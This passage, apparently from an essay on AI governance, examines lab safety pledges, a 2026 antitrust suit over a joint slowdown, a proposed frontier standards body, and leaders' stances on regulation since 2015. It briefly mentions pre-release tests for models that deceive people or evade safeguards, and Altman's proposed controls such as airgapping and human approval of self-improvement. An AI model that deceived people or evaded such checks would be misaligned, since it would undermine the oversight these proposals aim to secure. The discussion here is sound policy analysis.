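The second step follows only if Anthropic's presence at the front makes others more careful than hurried. OpenAI and Google published similar policies within eight months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence that it does. But a strong competitor is one of the things that make a race dangerous, and by 2026 Anthropic had one of the best models in the world. Everything Kaplan said was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and presumably knew that it had competitors. The difference was that Anthropic might soon have to give something up to keep the promise.

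OpenAI promised to stop competing if it fell behind a careful rival, whereas Anthropic's new condition commits it to delay if it is ahead. If both companies judged their positions honestly, the two promises would complement each other fairly well. But OpenAI can avoid acting by believing that it leads, and Anthropic by believing that it doesn't. Anthropic's condition makes sense in the race model, where a leader has room to take more precautions as its lead grows, but it offers little protection when several companies are close together.

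### The lawsuit over slowing down together

A company that would fall behind by slowing down alone could agree with its competitors to slow down together. In July 2026 senior employees at several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally and called on the government to support a global effort. On September 12th Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

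Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

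American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, in order to preserve the kinds of competition that help customers. Askell and colleagues use the example of a price war, which is bad for the companies fighting it and good for nearly everybody else. The law therefore stops companies from agreeing to end one. A race to cut safety tests harms the public as well as the companies, but a court can't assume that a pact between rivals benefits the public just because the companies mention safety.

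The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could kill everyone and argues that private deals between the most powerful companies make this more likely.

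The companies can lawfully make the kind of unilateral promise that Anthropic had just abandoned as pointless. A joint promise with competitors might work, but it could be illegal.

The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Rivals who independently decide to do the same thing haven't made one, and it is a stretch to call three approving replies to an essay a contract. None of the companies had visibly slowed down by the time of the lawsuit, so the subscribers may also struggle to show what they lost. Even if they prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

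According to Huamani, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but he wanted a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver, which may be right for much of it. Askell and colleagues stressed that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete as hard as ever on research. An agreement to run the same tests before a release is easier to defend than one about how fast to develop AI, but the race model gives the most reason to want an agreement about speed.

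### A regulator run by the companies

Two months earlier, Hassabis had suggested a way around the problem in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14th, 2026. He called for an American standards body for the most capable models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. As Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, FINRA is a nonprofit that the brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

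Under his plan, the body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a "Frontier Model", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Start-up and university models that scored below the threshold would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

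This is quite a change for somebody who had come to prefer trust to formal structures, though the frequent updates address his objection to drawing lines years in advance. He might persuade Google to be careful but had no such influence over OpenAI, and a body that tests every company solves that problem.

Rivals liked the idea. Fortune (2026) reported endorsements from Satya Nadella and from Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft's AI division. Hassabis said the leaders of the other big laboratories agreed "at a high level" and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing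 for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The plan lost its government role when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead by themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in late September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body.

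The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its resemblance to FINRA is weakest where FINRA is strongest:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal | None |
| Who pays | Brokers | Mostly AI companies | Not announced |
| Who must take part | Most brokers, by law | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer selling in America | Not announced |
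| Penalty for failing | Fines or expulsion from the business | No release in America, once tests are compulsory | Not announced |

Other industries have tried self-regulation both with and without government support. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Researchers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose penalties, while the chemical programme had no such support. This suggests that the AI companies chose the less effective design, though only after the government refused to back it.

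The antitrust problem may also be worse without government involvement. American courts have protected some stock exchange rules from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises the exchanges, and a private authority would have no such supervisor. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three companies were already discussing the body before Amodei's essay. Talks about testing standards are normal in many industries, but the subscribers' lawyers will probably want to review records of these talks for antitrust risk.

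Competitors outside the group are suspicious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a stake too, since he sells competing models, but the worry is reasonable. The three companies could write tests that suit their own models, and certifying auditors would give them some say over who checks everybody else. Independent directors, which Hassabis had proposed for his own version, would help.

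The authority could also have too little power. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover any frontier model released in America, wherever its developer was based. Unless a law requires companies to submit their models, the authority can test only those submitted voluntarily, and a developer in China or California can avoid the 30-day wait by not taking part.

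## Asking governments to regulate, and how companies replied

Unlike the companies' own standards authority, a government can force unwilling developers to follow rules. Altman and Musk say they were asking for such regulation in 2015, before they founded OpenAI. Zuckerberg thought the warnings behind such requests were alarmist, and other companies told governments that existing law was mostly adequate.

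People who call for AI regulation may want different things. Some want a regulator for advanced AI that can inspect the laboratories trying to build it and perhaps stop them. Some want rules on one use, such as police use of face recognition. Others say that governments should regulate AI but name no bill, agency or penalty. A company risks almost nothing by supporting regulation in general, because it can still oppose every bill. Rules on one use may shut it out of a market, and a regulator of advanced AI might one day halt its most important product.

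### Altman's essay and the regulation letter

Altman published his appeal in the first week of March 2015, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked all governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". He wanted a new agency in the United States, because he thought the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He asked for five things:

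- Regulators should watch for groups that are training such a machine or getting help from one. Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, but not how they work.
- Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no outside connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman machine should have rules built in. It must not harm humanity, and it should detect other such machines but otherwise have no effect on the world.
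- Groups that comply should get plenty of research money, especially for safety.
- Governments should work out a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

Altman admitted that this was not nearly specific enough. Nobody knew how to build in the rules he wanted, and he doubted that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents, since people would always be the weak link. He was more confident about enforcement, because building such a machine would probably take a lot of money, and most venture investors and large companies don't want to break major laws.

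The most practical of the five proposals was that companies show regulators their current capabilities. It required no breakthrough, and Hassabis's 2026 plan to test models before release relies on much the same idea. Altman thanked Dario Amodei "especially" for reading drafts, and eleven years later Amodei called for a federal agency that could block releases.

Altman also planned an open letter. In the June 2015 email that set out his plan for the new laboratory, he told Musk that they should hold back "the regulation letter" until the laboratory was under way. He could then release it with a note saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and he expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" to the email, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and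 OpenAI blog)*.

Altman probably never released the letter. In an August 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released it on October 28th, 2015. But the Future of Life Institute's website gives that date for a different letter, on research priorities, that came out of the Puerto Rico conference. The date is wrong even for that letter, which Galef (2015) had announced on January 11th in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The lawyers most likely confused the two letters, and they had dropped the claim by November 2024. October would also have been too early because Altman planned to wait for OpenAI's launch, which was in December.

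The delay made tactical sense, because a letter from people building AI might have carried more weight than one from an investor. But it also meant that Altman would not ask for regulation until he had a laboratory that would be subject to it.

### Musk's meeting with Obama

Musk says he took the same request to President Barack Obama. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama "to encourage AI regulation", not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Fortune (2023), reporting the tweet, noted that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. The extract from Isaacson's biography published by Time puts the one-on-one meeting in May 2015. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it", but that he realised the president was not going to do anything about it.

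At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he "really just wanted to warn" Obama about AI. William Savitt, for OpenAI, asked whether anybody except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He also asked for press reports or White House statements, and whether Musk had ever posted on Twitter about regulating AI. Musk couldn't say offhand, according to *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up*, a post from The Verge's live coverage. Musk had done so in his tweet about Obama, but that tweet is also his own account, posted eight years after the meeting and about a month after he incorporated xAI.

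Musk's account is plausible, since he was warning nearly everyone about AI at the time. Obama's later actions fit the account, but they would also fit a meeting about something else. In October 2016 Obama told Wired that early in a technology's life "a thousand flowers should bloom" and government should regulate with a light touch. In a report on AI that month, his administration concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It did recommend that companies keep the government informed of progress and of milestones they expected to reach soon, which was close to the first item on Altman's list, but voluntary.

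### Musk and the governors

Musk made his next major appeal on July 15th, 2017, when he told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was "a rare case where I think we need to be proactive in regulation" (transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*). He said governments normally make rules after a lot of bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI. As an example, he described a system meant to raise the value of defence investments that did so by using hacking and fake news to start a war, Fortune (2017) reported.

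Musk called for a regulatory body, according to Higgins in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. When the governors of Colorado and Arizona pressed him for details, he said that government should first understand AI better. He expected this to be enough to persuade them. "Once there is awareness, you will be extremely scared," he said in remarks quoted by The Nevada Independent. He said companies might "squawk" and threaten to leave the country, but he doubted they would go, noting that Boeing had stayed in America despite regulation.

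Earlier in the same session, Musk had warned that "regulations are immortal" because officials rarely go back and remove rules that no longer make sense, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that he also met privately with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut to discuss laws on whether carmakers could sell directly to customers. Tesla wanted a particular change to those laws, whereas on AI Musk asked for a body to study the subject before writing rules. That request was sensible, but it gave governors no specific legislation to act on.

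### Zuckerberg's replies

Zuckerberg had been trying to change Musk's mind since 2014. On November 19th that year he invited Musk to dinner at his house in Palo Alto with LeCun, another Facebook researcher and two executives, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). They failed to persuade him. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

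In 2016, Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical." He argued that AI was already helping people, for instance by diagnosing skin cancer from a phone as accurately as the best dermatologist, and that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disasters. "Hysterical" comes from a second-hand summary of remarks he made in Germany, so it may not be his exact word.

Eight days after Musk's speech to the governors, Zuckerberg said while answering questions on Facebook video that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Fortune (2017) noted that he did not name Musk in that remark. According to TechCentral, he also said people should not call for AI to slow down. His main example was road deaths, and IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him as saying, "If you're arguing against AI you're arguing against safer cars". Musk replied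 on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

Musk had not argued against AI, however, and Tesla was trying to build the kind of cars Zuckerberg had in mind. A regulator that watched for superintelligence could have left driverless cars to the agencies already responsible for road safety. Zuckerberg's reply is more convincing as a warning about public opinion. If voters hear mostly about killer machines, politicians may restrict harmless ones, because only the harmless ones exist.

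Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme. He said the threat had not arrived, but people should use the calm to prepare. By then Zuckerberg's position had shifted a little. In April 2018 he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and called this a central question for the coming decade.

### What companies told governments

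The companies' formal statements were more polite than the quarrel and mostly closer to Zuckerberg's view. In 2016 the White House asked the public how to prepare for AI and received 161 responses from companies, academics and others. Officials summarised the general view, which was that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable for the time being and that agencies could adapt existing rules as needed. The summary doesn't separate the companies' views from everyone else's, but probably few companies objected to it.

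In its January 2019 paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, Google asked governments to clarify what they expected in five areas: safety, liability, the role of human oversight, how to explain AI decisions, and how to judge fairness. Otherwise, Google thought self-regulation under existing law would "continue to suffice" in the vast majority of cases.

Microsoft asked for more regulation, but only of face recognition. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to regulate the technology, and in December he set out what a law should contain. Companies would have to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias. People would have to review decisions with serious consequences, and police would usually need a court order to track a particular person. Smith feared a "race to the bottom" in which a company that turned down sales would lose them to one that did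 not.

Sundar Pichai gave Google's best-known endorsement of regulation in the Financial Times in January 2020, writing that AI was "too important not to" regulate. He recommended building on existing rules, such as Europe's privacy law, and weighing harms against benefits, but he did not endorse a bill. In Brussels the same day, he said he was open to a temporary European ban on face recognition in public places. Microsoft's Brad Smith preferred narrower rules to a ban, which he compared to using a "scalpel" instead of a "meat cleaver". Microsoft sold general-purpose face recognition and Google did not, so each man recommended the policy that would cost his own company less.

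### What they did about actual bills

Microsoft got much of what it wanted in its home state of Washington, which passed a law on government use of face recognition in March 2020. The law requires human review, independent testing and, in most cases, a warrant for continuous surveillance. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium and objected that the law would let agencies keep using the technology.

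Companies were less supportive when lawmakers considered regulating their main AI models. The European Commission's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or policing, and legislators later considered extending these duties to general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft argued that the burden should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, not on the company that built it. OpenAI made a similar case in a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, writing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The journalist Billy Perrigo obtained the paper and published it in TIME in June 2023. OpenAI told TIME that officials had asked for its views.

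Perrigo's report came a month after Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Within days of testifying, he also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since someone can want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3. But he asked for strict rules in the US, which had no bill, and resisted them in Europe, where legislators were about to vote.

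The companies won only part of what they wanted in Europe. The final law does not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it imposes duties on developers of these models and requires those with the most powerful ones to test them for serious dangers and report incidents. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

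California's 2024 bill SB 1047 tested companies more directly, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that California's might drive engineers away. Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency for advanced AI, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, though he called it "a tough call". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models based on their size and not on where people used them.

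| | General position | Conduct on actual laws |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | New agency (2015), licences (2023) | Sought lighter European rules, opposed SB 1047 |
| Musk and xAI | Regulatory body (2017) | Supported SB 1047, signed part of Europe's code, fought a Colorado law |
| Google | Existing law mostly enough (2019), regulation needed (2020) | Sought lighter European rules, objected to SB 1047, signed Europe's code |
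| Microsoft | Face recognition law (2018) | Backed Washington's law, sought lighter European rules, signed Europe's code |
| Zuckerberg and Meta | Doomsday talk irresponsible (2017) | Objected to SB 1047, refused Europe's code |

Zuckerberg is the most consistent in this comparison, though not necessarily right. Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he told the governors, because the bill would have covered xAI, though it would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by algorithms, and The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender* reports that Savitt brought up in court Musk's fight against it. A person can fear extinction and still dislike that law, but Musk had told the governors that governments are usually too slow, and Colorado had acted early.

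### The argument that it was too early

Zuckerberg and the Obama administration had overlapping reasons for waiting, which together make this argument:

1. Machines more capable than people are decades away.
2. Nobody knows what form they will take, so rules written now will aim at the wrong things.
3. Rules may meanwhile delay technology that saves lives.
4. So governments should wait until the danger is clearer.

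Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machines were probably decades off, but he thought work on safeguards had to start early because it would require a great deal of research. Laws also take time. Europe took more than four years to get from a proposal to legal duties on general-purpose models. To have a law in force when a danger arrives, lawmakers have to start years earlier, when the danger may still look like science fiction.

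The worry that regulation would target the wrong things has proved sound. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them while ChatGPT was spreading. The problem is worse if regulations are immortal, as Musk remarked, because a badly aimed rule may outlive the people who wrote it. Lawmakers can limit this danger by giving a rule an expiry date.

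The argument was therefore a good reason not to write detailed rules in 2015, but a weak reason not to ask laboratories to report what their systems could do. Reporting would not have delayed cancer tests or driverless cars, and it would have helped governments judge how much time they had.

### The argument that existing law was enough

Google's 2019 paper and the official summary of the 2016 responses suggest a different case, which does not depend on when superintelligence arrives:

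1. AI does harm when somebody uses it for something, such as driving, lending or medicine.
2. Expert regulators already oversee most of these activities.
3. Companies that cause harm can be sued, which gives them a reason to be careful.
4. So a new regulator would mostly duplicate what exists.

This argument is persuasive for a system that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator knows far more than a new AI agency would about what happens when a doctor misses a tumour. It is much less persuasive for a general-purpose model, which may be used in many industries without belonging to any of them. Altman was also worried about accidents during development, before anyone had used the system, and no road or medical regulator was watching for those.

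Lawsuits also become a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap, but imposing them would take a new law.

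### The argument that founders want regulatory capture

Lawmakers have an old reason to be wary when an industry asks for rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, often by keeping competitors out. Critics apply the idea to AI like this:

1. Licences and audits cost a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than they cost a start-up.
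2. Founders of leading laboratories have the money and expertise to help write the rules.
3. They will favour rules that they can meet and their competitors can't.
4. So lawmakers should turn down their requests.

The cost of a licence illustrates the first premise. A fee of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The sponsor of Washington's face recognition law was a Microsoft employee, which shows how close a company can get to the drafting. Altman's 2015 essay may be another example, since he asked for public money for laboratories that followed the rules and proposed founding a laboratory less than three months later.

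Founders usually reply that they would exempt small companies. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence but wanted no licences or audits for models "below a significant capability threshold". The blog Jabberwocking called the proposal "pie in the sky", saying it would regulate only systems that might be 20 years away. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, similarly told Democracy Now! that Altman welcomed regulation in the Senate but tried to shift the burden to future models.

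This accusation differs from Stigler's. A founder who wants to keep competitors out needs expensive rules that take effect soon, while one who wants to be left alone needs rules that apply to somebody else or to the distant future. SB 1047 helps distinguish the two motives. The bill exempted nearly every start-up, but a jump in a competitor's costs at the $100 million threshold would have made the leading companies' position more secure. OpenAI and Google therefore had some reason to support the bill if they mainly wanted protection from newcomers. They opposed it, which suggests that they cared more about avoiding the cost and the scrutiny.

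A rule may help a large company and still protect the public, as tests for new medicines do. Lawmakers can take a founder's warning seriously without letting the founder write the bill, and can ask people with no stake in a laboratory to set the threshold. The founders' requests did not lead to a federal licensing agency, and that may have been a bigger problem for the public than the regulatory capture that critics predicted.

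### Where the same leaders stood by 2026

Altman had become less enthusiastic about licences by May 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. That year Brockman, still OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against letting AI laws differ from state to state.

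Altman then moved partway back toward his 2015 position. In July 2026 more than 1,200 laboratory employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the call for government help in slowing AI down. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he had talked to the White House about building the tools for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He wanted the government to have the option of slowing development later, a weaker request than his 2015 call for safeguards before anyone built a superhuman machine.

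Zuckerberg's position changed less. On the day the petition came out, he argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Musk had made nearly the same argument for OpenAI in 2016.

Musk was still saying in court that AI might kill everyone. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, before the jury came in, that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company "in the exact same space".
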